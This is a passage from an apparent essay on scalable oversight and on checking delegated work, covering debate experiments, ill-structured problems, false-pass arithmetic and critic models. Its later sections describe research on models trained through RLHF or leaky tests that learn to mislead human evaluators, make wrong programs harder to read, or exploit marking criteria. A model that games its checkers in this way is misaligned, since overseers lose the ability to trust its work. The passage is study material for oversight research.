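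The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not that this task needs it. Guan and colleagues used only images for which the vote was already fairly clear, and they point out that a verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about 76 views. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to decide what to ask next, and their test did neither.

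### Experiments with human and model judges

Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on handwritten digits in 2018. Two agents saw the whole image, defended different digits, and took turns revealing a pixel to a judge who saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when the agents chose them in a debate. The dishonest agent could choose which pixels to show but could not invent any, which made the honest agent's job easier.

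Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) later ran a similar test with text. Human judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while human debaters quoted from the text. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a *consultancy*, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many of the errors in these consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

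Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with model judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

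That last result matters most for delegated research. In the story experiments, the judge lacked information that a quotation from the text could supply. Someone reviewing research usually has the paper but lacks the expertise to assess it, which is closer to the tasks where debate gave mixed results.

Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) have since tested debate on a more contested subject, asking people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Two opposing AI advisers improved accuracy by about 10% compared with one. Zhang and colleagues tested questioning by a single verifier, using only language models. One model answered hard questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, while the verifier challenged its answers. The answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs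 of models. In two stress tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model had been told to defend. None of these experiments used an open research question, because the researchers needed known answers to score the judges.

### Can research judgements be split up?

Debate and spot checks both depend on people answering small questions correctly. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* works on debates between AI systems with a human moderator, and hopes that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something the human fully understood. For research, that would mean dividing a large judgement into small, mostly independent ones that people get right.

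Some parts of research can be checked separately. If a study claims that a job-training programme raised wages, a reviewer can check whether the tables match the data, whether the sample has the stated size, and whether the code does what the text describes. Judging whether the people who joined were already more ambitious than those who did not requires looking at the whole study. It is harder still to tell whether everyone has missed another explanation, because no part of the paper contains the answer. Debate can help with the last two questions if the opponent thinks of the right objection, but a spot check of the paper can't.

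Even small questions can be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by William Saunders and others in 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Part of the problem is that errors add up. A judge who is right about each step 99% of the time gets 50 independent steps all right about 61% of the time, and at 95% this falls to 8%. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, as Zhang and colleagues note, but it also adds a chance that a true claim is wrongly rejected. They show that splitting a review into parts helps only if each part becomes enough easier to make up for the larger number of parts.

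An expert's reasons may also not break down into small steps. Barnes and Christiano believe that there are far more questions on which experts can justifiably be 90% confident than questions on which they could quickly write an equally convincing argument that a layperson can check step by step. A chemist may expect a reaction to fail because it resembles dozens that have failed. To persuade a layperson, she would have to argue from simpler principles. That argument may be much longer, and it may not be the reason she expects the reaction to fail.

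The small judgements are not always independent either. Suppose an assessment rests on 1,000 of them, and 200 concern a statistical method that the whole field misunderstands. Those 200 answers will all be wrong, and asking nine reviewers instead of one won't help if all nine learned the same thing. A spot check won't reveal the mistake because it compares the prover's answers with the reviewers' own. As Zhang and colleagues observe, these protocols treat human judgements as defining what is correct. They therefore guarantee only that the result matches what the reviewers would have concluded if they had answered every question, and that conclusion may be false.

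Like the classical protocols, those of Chen and colleagues need a description of the computation, here the list of small questions and the rule for combining the answers. Their paper leaves open what to do when people don't know how to perform the task and have no such description. Much research is like this, because nobody can list in advance the small questions that would settle whether a new theory is good. An AI system could propose the questions, but people would still have to decide whether they were the right ones, which may take as much expertise as judging the theory.

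## Design and strategy: tasks with no agreed test

Houses, transport policies and company strategies, like new theories, come without a complete list of questions to check them against. Much of the vocabulary for such tasks comes from two papers published in 1973.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six features of a *well-structured problem*. The first is "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution" and a mechanical way of applying it. The others require that the solver can represent every state of the problem, every move and all the relevant knowledge. Any predictions about the outside world must also be completely accurate, and all of this must take a feasible amount of computation. An *ill-structured problem* lacks some of these features.

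A program can check a finished proof in formal logic, but no such test exists for the design of a house. An architect who isn't copying a standard plan starts with a budget and a few facts about the family's needs, and adds criteria as she works. When she gets to the heating, she remembers or looks up that the system should keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and that part of the job then has an exact test. Simon calls such a problem well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

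So the test and the design develop together, which makes checking harder for anyone who sees only the finished drawings. Simon points out that a house may meet every requirement that comes to mind at the final inspection and still violate one that the architect satisfied earlier and then forgot. Other suitable criteria may never occur to anyone. An outside checker has to work out the criteria again or trust the architect's list.

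Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess is ill structured in practice, because no player can calculate the best move and a program has to rely on an estimate of how good each position is. He wanted to show that computers could tackle ill-structured problems with familiar methods, one well-structured piece at a time. But the whole problem can remain ill structured. In his example of designing a new battleship, some fourteen departments each have a fairly definite task, yet the overall process meets none of his criteria for a well-structured problem.

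Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were more pessimistic in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. Wicked problems have "no stopping rule", so a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, whereas someone solving an equation knows when it is solved. There is also "no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution", because a policy's consequences continue for years and the later ones may outweigh the early gains. Planners also can't experiment freely, since a city can't easily undo a motorway it built as a trial.

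Simon's architect lacks a criterion because she hasn't worked it out yet, but in policy, people who have worked out their criteria may still disagree. Rittel and Webber argue that a society with many different values has no indisputable public good and no objective definition of fairness. For example, a new road may shorten commuters' journeys but cut a neighbourhood in two. A more careful inspector could find a requirement the architect forgot, but no inspector could determine how much commuting time the road must save to justify dividing the neighbourhood.

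### The best refrigerator

An ordinary purchase can raise the same difficulty. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a reader asked Wentworth whether he expected AGI to solve problems outside NP. He answered that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave the example of buying the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. To put that task in NP, he would have to write a formula that can be satisfied exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one, which he had no idea how to do.

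Even the financial part of the test is awkward. Say refrigerator A costs $700 and uses 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, while B costs $900 and uses 300. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, B saves $15 a year and takes more than 13 years to repay the extra $200, so which one is cheaper depends on how long they last. If B is also quieter, the test must include a price for quiet. The result also depends on whether the buyer will move to a smaller flat or have children, and how much he will mind bending down to the freezer drawer when he is sixty.

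Wentworth adds that even a perfect simulation of him would not be enough, because his long-term values are not the same as what he says he wants or what he chooses. An AI's mathematical proof that one refrigerator was the best wouldn't help either, because he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

Another commenter thought that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a formal question that somebody has already written down. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is probably outside NP, but anyone can describe a slow method, such as trying every assignment and counting the ones that work. Nobody can describe any method, slow or fast, for choosing the best refrigerator. If Wentworth could write down a quick way to score one refrigerator, the problem would be in P, because he could score every model on sale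 and take the best.

This reply is right, and even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't help the optimists, because it wouldn't apply to choosing a refrigerator. But "outside NP" suggests that the task needs too much computation, and more computation wouldn't help here. A shop may stock 200 models, and a computer with a scoring rule could rank them in a moment. The buyer doesn't have that rule, and he needs it as much to judge someone else's choice as to make his own.

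### Knowing which questions to ask

A checker finds a flaw only by asking a question whose answer would reveal it. Open-ended tasks come with no list of these questions, and knowing which ones to ask is a large part of the expertise. Wentworth concludes that people who delegate work they don't understand will usually be unable to check it.

One commenter describes a customer who orders an app with only a vague idea of what he wants. The programmer explains how the app works, and after a long discussion the customer can tell that it isn't what he wants. He may still not know what to ask for instead, and he has to rely on the programmer to point out what he hasn't considered.

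A commenter who writes software says that checking gets harder as the question gets broader. He can review a colleague's finished code much faster than he could have written it, but he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build unless he knows the plan for the whole project. To be confident that the company is taking the product in the right direction, he would rather make the decision himself.

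How widely the argument applies depends on whether a checker can find the right questions to ask without being able to do the work. Sometimes she can. A surveyor who couldn't design a house may know exactly where damp gets in, and a home buyer with neither skill can hire the surveyor. But the buyer then has to recognise a good surveyor, and Christiano himself treats judging whether someone is good at a job as hard.

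Optimists reply that people can recognise good ideas they could never have had. One commenter says it is much easier to judge whether a situation is good than to bring a good one about. He thinks social reformers mistakenly assume that they could design a better custom as easily as they can see that an existing one is wrong. This supports the claim that recognising is easier than producing, but the reformers are judging a custom that people already live under, which is easier than judging a proposed one from its description.

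Products are easier to check, because buyers can try them. Anyone can tell that a chair is comfortable to sit on, that a bottle holds water, or that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, without knowing how to make one. Wentworth accepts this, but argues that people can delegate whatever they can easily check, so the main obstacle becomes achieving the important properties that are hard to check. Nearly every chair on sale will hold a person's weight, because buyers would return one that didn't, but chairs differ in how they affect a person's back over ten years, which is hard to check before buying.

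A buyer rarely needs the best refrigerator, only one that keeps food below 40°F, fits the gap in the kitchen and costs less than $900. Anyone can write that test in a minute. One commenter points out that buyers have far too little time to find every possible improvement, and that it's fine to miss some as long as the purchase makes life better. He adds that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers good points he hadn't noticed.

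By this standard, most of Wentworth's household faults are missed improvements rather than failures. But the lower standard helps only if the test separates tolerable faults from serious ones. A refrigerator that wastes $15 a year and one with dangerous wiring can both pass the one-minute test. Shoppers can ignore the wiring because safety bodies have written tests for it, but a new kind of product may have no such tests.

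### The second hose

Wentworth and Christiano once tried to settle a small part of their disagreement with an experiment. A portable air conditioner blows hot air out of the window through a hose. A one-hose model takes that air from the room, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A two-hose model draws the air from outdoors and avoids most of the leak. Wentworth believed that one-hose models were badly inefficient and sold well only because buyers noticed the cold air coming out of the front but not the warm air leaking in.

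Christiano estimated the loss with a formula. Each unit of air that leaves carries out heat in proportion to the exhaust temperature minus the indoor temperature. Each unit that leaks in brings back heat in proportion to the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature. The fraction of the cooling that the machine loses is therefore

(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

If it is 80°F indoors and 90°F outdoors and the exhaust is 120°F, the loss is 10/40, or 25%. Christiano estimated a loss of 25–30%, which meant that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by 33–43%. Wentworth (2022), in *Preregistration*, predicted an increase of at least 50%, and most likely about 100%. He then taped a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner, hung thermometers around the room, and published the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*.

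| Measure | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from the second hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room cooler than outdoors, low fan (the measure he had announced) | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Room cooler than outdoors, high fan (the measure he had announced) | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Room cooler than with the machine off, high fan (chosen afterwards) | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | about 100% |

Both men were wrong on the measure they had agreed to use, and a control test showed why. With the machine off, the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool, so much of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures did not come from the air conditioner. When Wentworth instead compared the room with its temperature when the machine was off, he found that the second hose roughly doubled the cooling. Christiano's formula was better than his forecast, because he had assumed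 the exhaust air would be much hotter than it was. With the measured temperatures, the formula predicted a gain of between 75% and 180%.

The later analysis is plausible, but Wentworth acknowledged choosing it after seeing the data, and he tested only one machine in one room. Subtracting the control difference of 13.1°F from the announced figures instead gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, a gain of about 60%. His main lesson was that the first measure people choose probably won't capture what they meant to measure. Commercial tests don't settle the matter either. RTINGS, a product-testing site, reports in its *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* that a two-hose model performed about as well as a rival without that design, but the machines also differ in other ways.

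The physics was easier to settle than Wentworth's main claim, which was that buyers would pay for a second hose if they understood the problem, since it would add at most $20 to a machine costing $300 to $500. An engineer in the comments replied that manufacturers have to consider box sizes, lorries and available parts, and that two-hose models are already on sale. The engineer also noted that the room had reached about 66°F even with one hose, so the machine passed the simple test of making a hot room comfortable.

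Christiano thought buyers were misled by perhaps 10%, far less than Wentworth claimed, because they judge an air conditioner mainly by how cool the room feels and because the official rating already gives one-hose models lower scores. According to *Preregistration*, that rating gives 80% of its weight to a day when it is only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors. With the exhaust 40°F above the indoor temperature, Christiano's formula gives a loss of 7.5% on such a day and 25% when the difference is 10°F. He agreed the rating was too generous, but by less than Wentworth believed.

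More temperature measurements would not have settled this argument, because the engineer and Wentworth disagreed about why companies leave out a cheap improvement. The engineer inferred that it isn't worth the trouble, while Wentworth inferred that customers can't see its value.

### Approval and quality

Anyone can check whether a given judge would approve a design within an hour by showing it to the judge and asking an hour later. Producing such a design may take months. When the test is a judge's approval, checking is therefore easier than producing, even for a task as open-ended as designing a house.

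In his best-known remark on P and NP, Aaronson wrote in 2006 that if P equalled NP, everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart. If a fast program could reproduce a listener's verdict on a score, it could serve as the checking program V in the definition of NP, and a fast algorithm for NP could then find a score that V accepts. That listener would enjoy the music, but whether it is good in any further sense is a separate question.

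For music, the difference between being liked and being good may be small, since much of a symphony's purpose is to give listeners pleasure. For jokes, it almost disappears. But a client can love the drawings for a house whose roof will leak, and a committee can admire the design of a bridge that will collapse.

The more time a judge has, the more closely approval matches quality. A client who spends a month with the plans, and pays a surveyor and a heating engineer to read them, will notice more than one who looks for an hour, but that review takes more time and money. A client who has lived in the house for ten years will notice still more, but too late to help anyone decide whether to build it. Approval can differ from quality by accident, when client and architect overlook the same thing, and the gap widens when producers aim for approval itself.

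### Outcomes that do not settle the question

Results often come late, though strategists sometimes say they will show who was right. One commenter below Wentworth's post recalls FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that professional investors regarded as an excellent investment until it collapsed in 2022. Every check the investors could make before then seemed to support them.

Many large decisions also happen only once. A company that merges with a rival and then loses money can't find out how it would have done alone. The directors can blame a recession and their critics the merger, and the accounts are consistent with both explanations.

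Even a quick, clear result may not show who was responsible. Wentworth describes a product that 100 workers build, which works only if all 100 do their part correctly and is too expensive to launch many times. In his example, he is one of the workers and makes a backup part as well as he can. The product fails, and he has no idea whether he did his job properly. Finding out which part failed would be a large and expensive project of its own, so he couldn't write a test for his work even afterwards.

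A hypothetical example shows how little he learns. If each worker succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the product works in only 37% of launches. After a failure, the chance that his own part was bad rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If one worker instead succeeds only 90% of the time, the product still works in 33% of launches, and it would take more than 2,000 launches to tell the two situations apart reliably.

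Wentworth has suggested penalising all 100 workers whenever the product fails, as if each of them had caused it. This gives everyone a reason to be careful without anybody having to check the parts or find the faulty one. But with these numbers the workers would face a penalty in 63% of launches, nearly always for someone else's mistake, and they would want much higher pay. The penalties would also do nothing to prevent mistakes that careful people make.

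### What prototypes, partial tests and forecasts can show

Architects build models because models predict some properties of the finished building better than anything else they have. Simon writes that an architect looking at a model can notice relations between the parts that she couldn't see in the plans. But a model doesn't show how the building will hold up after twenty years of rain. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and nobody predicted how New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

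A prototype reveals faults that appear at its scale, under the test conditions and within the time available. Sitting in a chair for ten minutes will show whether it wobbles, but not whether an afternoon's work in it causes a sore neck. Software suits prototyping because the prototype can be the product itself. One commenter says his first attempts at a program usually fail for reasons he didn't foresee, so he learns a lot when a program passes its tests without doing anything strange.

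Partial tests work better for rejecting a candidate than for accepting one. A house design fails if its heating can't keep the house at 70°F in the cold, whatever its other merits. But passing that test may not show whether the boiler is too loud for the bedroom beside it. The battleship designers met this problem near the end of the process, when they found that the departments' requirements overlapped and couldn't all be fully met. They settled the conflicts at round-table conferences. None of the separate tests could have shown which compromise would harm the ship least.

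How much a partial test reveals also depends on the conditions it covers. The official rating for air conditioners is exact and repeatable, but it misleads people who live in hot places because it gives most weight to performance on mild days.

Forecasts turn a judgement about the future into something people can check later. Wentworth could not quietly ignore the 10% and 19% results, because he had already published his prediction. Writing down the measure in advance protects against changing it to suit the results, but not against choosing the wrong measure, as his experiment showed.

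A track record can show whether a forecaster deserves trust, but it takes a long time to build. Telling someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is right 60% of the time takes about 240 similar yes-or-no forecasts, if the chance of confusing them is to be 5% in either direction. A weather forecaster makes that many in a year, while a chief executive may decide on three or four mergers in a career. Short-term forecasts, such as next quarter's sales, can supplement a thin record, but only as far as skill at predicting next quarter carries over to predicting the next decade.

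### The cost of writing the test

Sometimes people can write an exact test if they are willing to do the work. Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who sends him a large chunk of C code for part of an app. Wentworth wants to know whether the code does what he asked and whether it has security holes. In principle, formal verification can answer both questions by proving that the program meets a specification. In practice, he says, expressing what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, if he understands what he wants well enough to express it at all.

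The seL4 kernel is the best-known case with published figures. A kernel is the core program of an operating system. It controls memory and decides what other programs may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof in 2009 that seL4's 8,700 lines of C met the kernel's specification.

| Part of the work | Approximate effort |
|---|---|
| Writing the abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
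| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse | 9 person-years |

Writing the specification took much less effort than the kernel, so Wentworth's claim about how hard it is to express what one wants is too pessimistic in this case. But the proof took five times as much effort as the kernel, or nine times with the tools included. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need about 6 person-years of proof, more than twice the effort of designing and writing one. The proof also assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions worked correctly, and Wentworth expects security experts to be suspicious of assumptions like these.

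A kernel is also unusually well suited to proof, because engineers can say exactly what it must do. The customer with the vague idea for an app can't hire a team to prove that the app meets his wishes until somebody has turned those wishes into a specification, which he doesn't know how to do himself.

Preparing a test is easier to justify when a task is repeated. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. A mathematics competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a programming exercise is quick to mark with a thorough set of test cases. If the tests take 40 hours to write and a minute to run, and reading a submission takes two hours, the tests save time overall from the twenty-first submission. In design and strategy, the same task seldom gets that many submissions. Rittel and Webber describe every wicked problem as essentially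 unique.

### A scale for tasks

Wei's five conditions for an easily checked task give a rough way to compare these examples. The placements below are judgements, and several could be a step higher or lower.

| Task | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | A check takes seconds | Many checks can run at once | The result closely tracks quality | The check ranks good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
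| Fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest hexagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a grid is right or wrong |
| Heating that keeps a house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside | Yes, once somebody has set the figures | Yes, by calculation | Yes | Mostly, since real walls differ from the plans | Yes, by running cost |
| A refrigerator that is good enough | Mostly | Minutes | Yes, from a catalogue | Fairly well, except for hidden faults | Roughly |
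| A good house | Partly | No | No | Loosely | Yes, but judges differ |
| A good company strategy | Often not | No, it can take years | No | Loosely, because luck plays a large part | Rarely |

The table shows that open-ended tasks can contain parts that are very easy to check, such as the heating in the house example. It also shows why no single remedy works for all the lower rows. Money can pay for faster or additional checks, but it can't make a city agree on what a neighbourhood is worth or make next decade's results available now.

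"A house design that one judge approves within an hour" would be easier to check than "a good house", because nobody would dispute whether the judge approved it. A program that learned to imitate the judge could give thousands of verdicts a minute and rank every design, so the task would seem to meet all five conditions and suit AI training well. The program's verdicts would closely match the judge's, but they would reflect a house's quality only as well as the judge can assess it in an hour.

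## Producers that aim at the checker's approval

A checker's error rate depends on who supplies the candidate solutions. A one-hour review may work well on drawings from careful architects but badly on drawings that somebody chose from thousands because they pass a one-hour review.

### When good candidates are rare

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and the checker passes 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 candidates, both for this checker and for one that passes only 0.01% of the bad ones.

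| | Candidates | Pass, with a 1% false-pass rate | Pass, with a 0.01% false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Bad | 99,900 | 999 | about 10 |
| Share of passing candidates that are good | | about 8% | about 90% |

A checker who wrongly accepts only one bad candidate in a hundred will still accept mostly bad work if good candidates are much rarer than that. If half the candidates were good, about 99% of what the same checker accepted would be good. So a company that tests its reviewers on work from its own staff may overestimate how well they will pick winners from a machine's guesses.

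Recognising more of the good candidates barely helps, since passing all 100 of them instead of 90 would raise the share of good work among the passes only from 8% to 9%. Generating more candidates doesn't help either. A producer who keeps trying until something passes needs about 92 attempts on average, and the result is still bad eleven times out of twelve. Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites work by Stroebl and colleagues showing that, for computer programs, false passes limit how well this method can do, however much computing power is used.

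A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of good work to about 89%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Running the same check again usually achieves nothing. For example, a wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests once will pass them every time.

### When the producer learns what passes

Suppose the producer learns from the verdicts and earns a reward for each pass. Of the 99,900 bad candidates, say 999 have a flaw that the checker can't detect, so they always pass, and the other 98,901 are obviously bad and never pass. The producer will first stop making the obviously bad ones.

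| Obviously bad candidates, for every 100 good ones and 999 with a hidden flaw | Bad candidates that pass | All candidates that pass | Passing candidates that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98,901 | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 8,991 | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| 999 | 50% | 52% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 8% |

The checker is the same in every row, but its false-pass rate rises from 1% to 100%. The accepted work is no better at the end than at the start, though somebody who watched only the pass rate would see it climb from 1% to 99% and might think the producer had become excellent. The accepted work can get worse with further training, because this checker rejects a tenth of the good candidates and none of those with a hidden flaw, so training favours the flawed ones.

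The producer in this example only repeats what worked, with no intent to deceive, which makes it the kind of implicit adversary Wentworth had in mind.

The sound checks in interactive proofs avoid this problem because the limit on their false passes holds for every prover. Even a very weak check can have such a limit. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by checking one of its speaker and room requirements at random. If there are 200 requirements, the check has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching a faulty schedule, whoever drew it up. An AI model that judges answers has no such limit. Its average accuracy may be high, but it can have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and training can push a producer towards the answers those biases favour.

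### Is a fake harder to make than the real thing?

In 2022 a reader asked Christiano whether checking is still easier than producing when the producer is an adversary. Christiano answered with the example of hardware for machine learning. He wrote that if people try their hardest to make something others will *think* is useful hardware, they will typically end up making useful hardware. He thought this was very probably true even of alien minds with quite different abilities.

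He agreed that someone could set out to make hardware that looks useful but isn't. He expected this to be much harder than making useful hardware, and finding an argument that exposes the fake to be much easier than making the fake. He said the same of scientific theories and of papers in theoretical computer science.

Other readers did not accept that conclusions from ordinary cases apply to hostile ones. One argued that when someone is trying hard to lie, checking what they say can be harder than finding out the truth without their help, especially if the checker doesn't know whether they are lying or about what. This reader expected that in espionage, hacking, fraud and corruption, checking would be at least as hard as doing.

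The two sides have different producers in mind. Christiano's first claim is about a producer who wants approval and doesn't care how they get it, like the one in the table. Such a producer does whatever wins approval most easily. For a computer chip, that probably means building a good one, because buyers can run their own programs on it and time them. For the nutritional supplements that Leike mentioned, a useless pill in an attractive bottle wins about as much approval as an effective one and costs far less to develop. So the claim holds only where buyers can test what they care about.

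His claim about exposing fakes depends, as debate does, on an opponent who can find the flaw and a judge who can follow the explanation. When an argument is obfuscated, even an expert opponent can't find the flaw.

### Training on human approval

Many developers train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model to score well with the second model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how this training affects the people who check the answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

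The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Then 35 paid participants had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

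| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from people judging the same kind of argument | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ratings from a public site for comparing chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

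The models hardly improved at the tasks. People who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become lazier. After training, the models' wrong arguments were more consistent and their wrong programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on correctness, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

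In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) cast doubt on the most alarming reading of these results. They went through the experiment's code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the reward saw no passage at all, so the reward did not favour the right answer over a plausible one. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

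They then repeated one of the three experiments with the full passages and a newer model, which they prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The missing passages therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference.

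Wen and colleagues answered that limited information is realistic, since real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of some evaluators, but the original paper did not mention the restriction and presented the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the experiment with programs, where they found milder cuts that affected about a third of the problem descriptions.

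A narrower result still holds. People who could see the passage accepted many more wrong answers from the model after the training than before, so selecting for persuasiveness does weaken a human check. But the one corrected experiment suggests that the effect depends on the training conditions. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could see the evidence for it, being right was apparently the easier way to earn reward, much as Christiano predicted for hardware.

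*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the paper counts became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims, and *paltering*, which means misading people with statements that are literally true. These results show that approval can rise while misleading language becomes more common, but they don't measure how often people accepted something false.

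Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue in *Position* that many studies attributing human-like misbehaviour to AI models need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

### Training against leaky tests

Software allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can swap one automatic checker for another and keep everything else the same. Chuyifei Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 simple programming tasks, rewarding one based on the original tests (about three per task) and the other based on a larger set (about 105 per task). After 400 training steps, Zhang scored both versions on new tasks using the larger set of tests.

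The small test set overstated the model's success by about 8 points, and at least 47% of the rewarded false passes were wrong code, rather than code that failed the larger set only because of a quirk in that set. Yet the model trained on the small set ended only 0.2 points behind the other model on new tasks. False passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model had already been making the same mistakes. False passes did not become more common in two other small models either.

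So a producer that learns from a faulty check does not always raise the false-pass rate, at least not quickly. Zhang's single-author preprint limits this claim to short tasks, small models and 400 steps, and it also cites contrary results. Egashira and colleagues found in controlled arithmetic tasks that systematic false passes could make training collapse, although random ones did much less harm. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models increasingly exploited written marking criteria as training continued. This second result is closer to open-ended work, where a marking scheme is often the best check available.

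### Critics that point out errors

If people miss flaws in polished work, a second model can look for them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They also asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to find. Other people then reviewed the summaries, without help or with eight criticisms from the model.

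Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it, and took about as long either way. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for reviewers who worked alone. Because assisted reviewers made more criticisms, they made about 0.4 invalid ones per summary instead of 0.2.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own work improved faster. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes critics will keep up with producers. However, the models could often tell that a summary was poor without being able to say what was wrong with it, which left a reviewer with no specific criticism to check. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that larger models were closing this gap.

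In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. Contractors inserted subtle bugs and confirmed that an existing critic model missed each one at least once in three tries. The researchers then trained a GPT-4-based critic on contractors' ratings of its criticisms.

The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had called flawless. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

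The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer reviews caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. Contractors who worked with the critic's suggestions caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms as to false passes. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags nine of these along with 10% of the sound programs. Only nine of its 108 alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the reviewer needs 18 hours to find nine bugs, which is little time for a bank's payment system. The calculation changes when alarms are harder to settle. A reviewer can run a program on the input that is supposed to break it, but an objection to a research design may take days to assess.

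Training a critic on people's ratings has the same problem, since the critic can also learn to sound convincing. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly for this reason. A contractor who knows where the bug is can see whether a review found it, whatever the review's style. In open-ended work, people rarely know in advance where the flaws are, although they can plant some. Explanations can also mislead people unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues describe a fact-checking experiment in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincingly wrong answers.

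### Training producers to be easy to check

Another approach changes the producer instead of helping the checker. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get the right answer to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They therefore trained three models in repeated rounds. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, one prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a second prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

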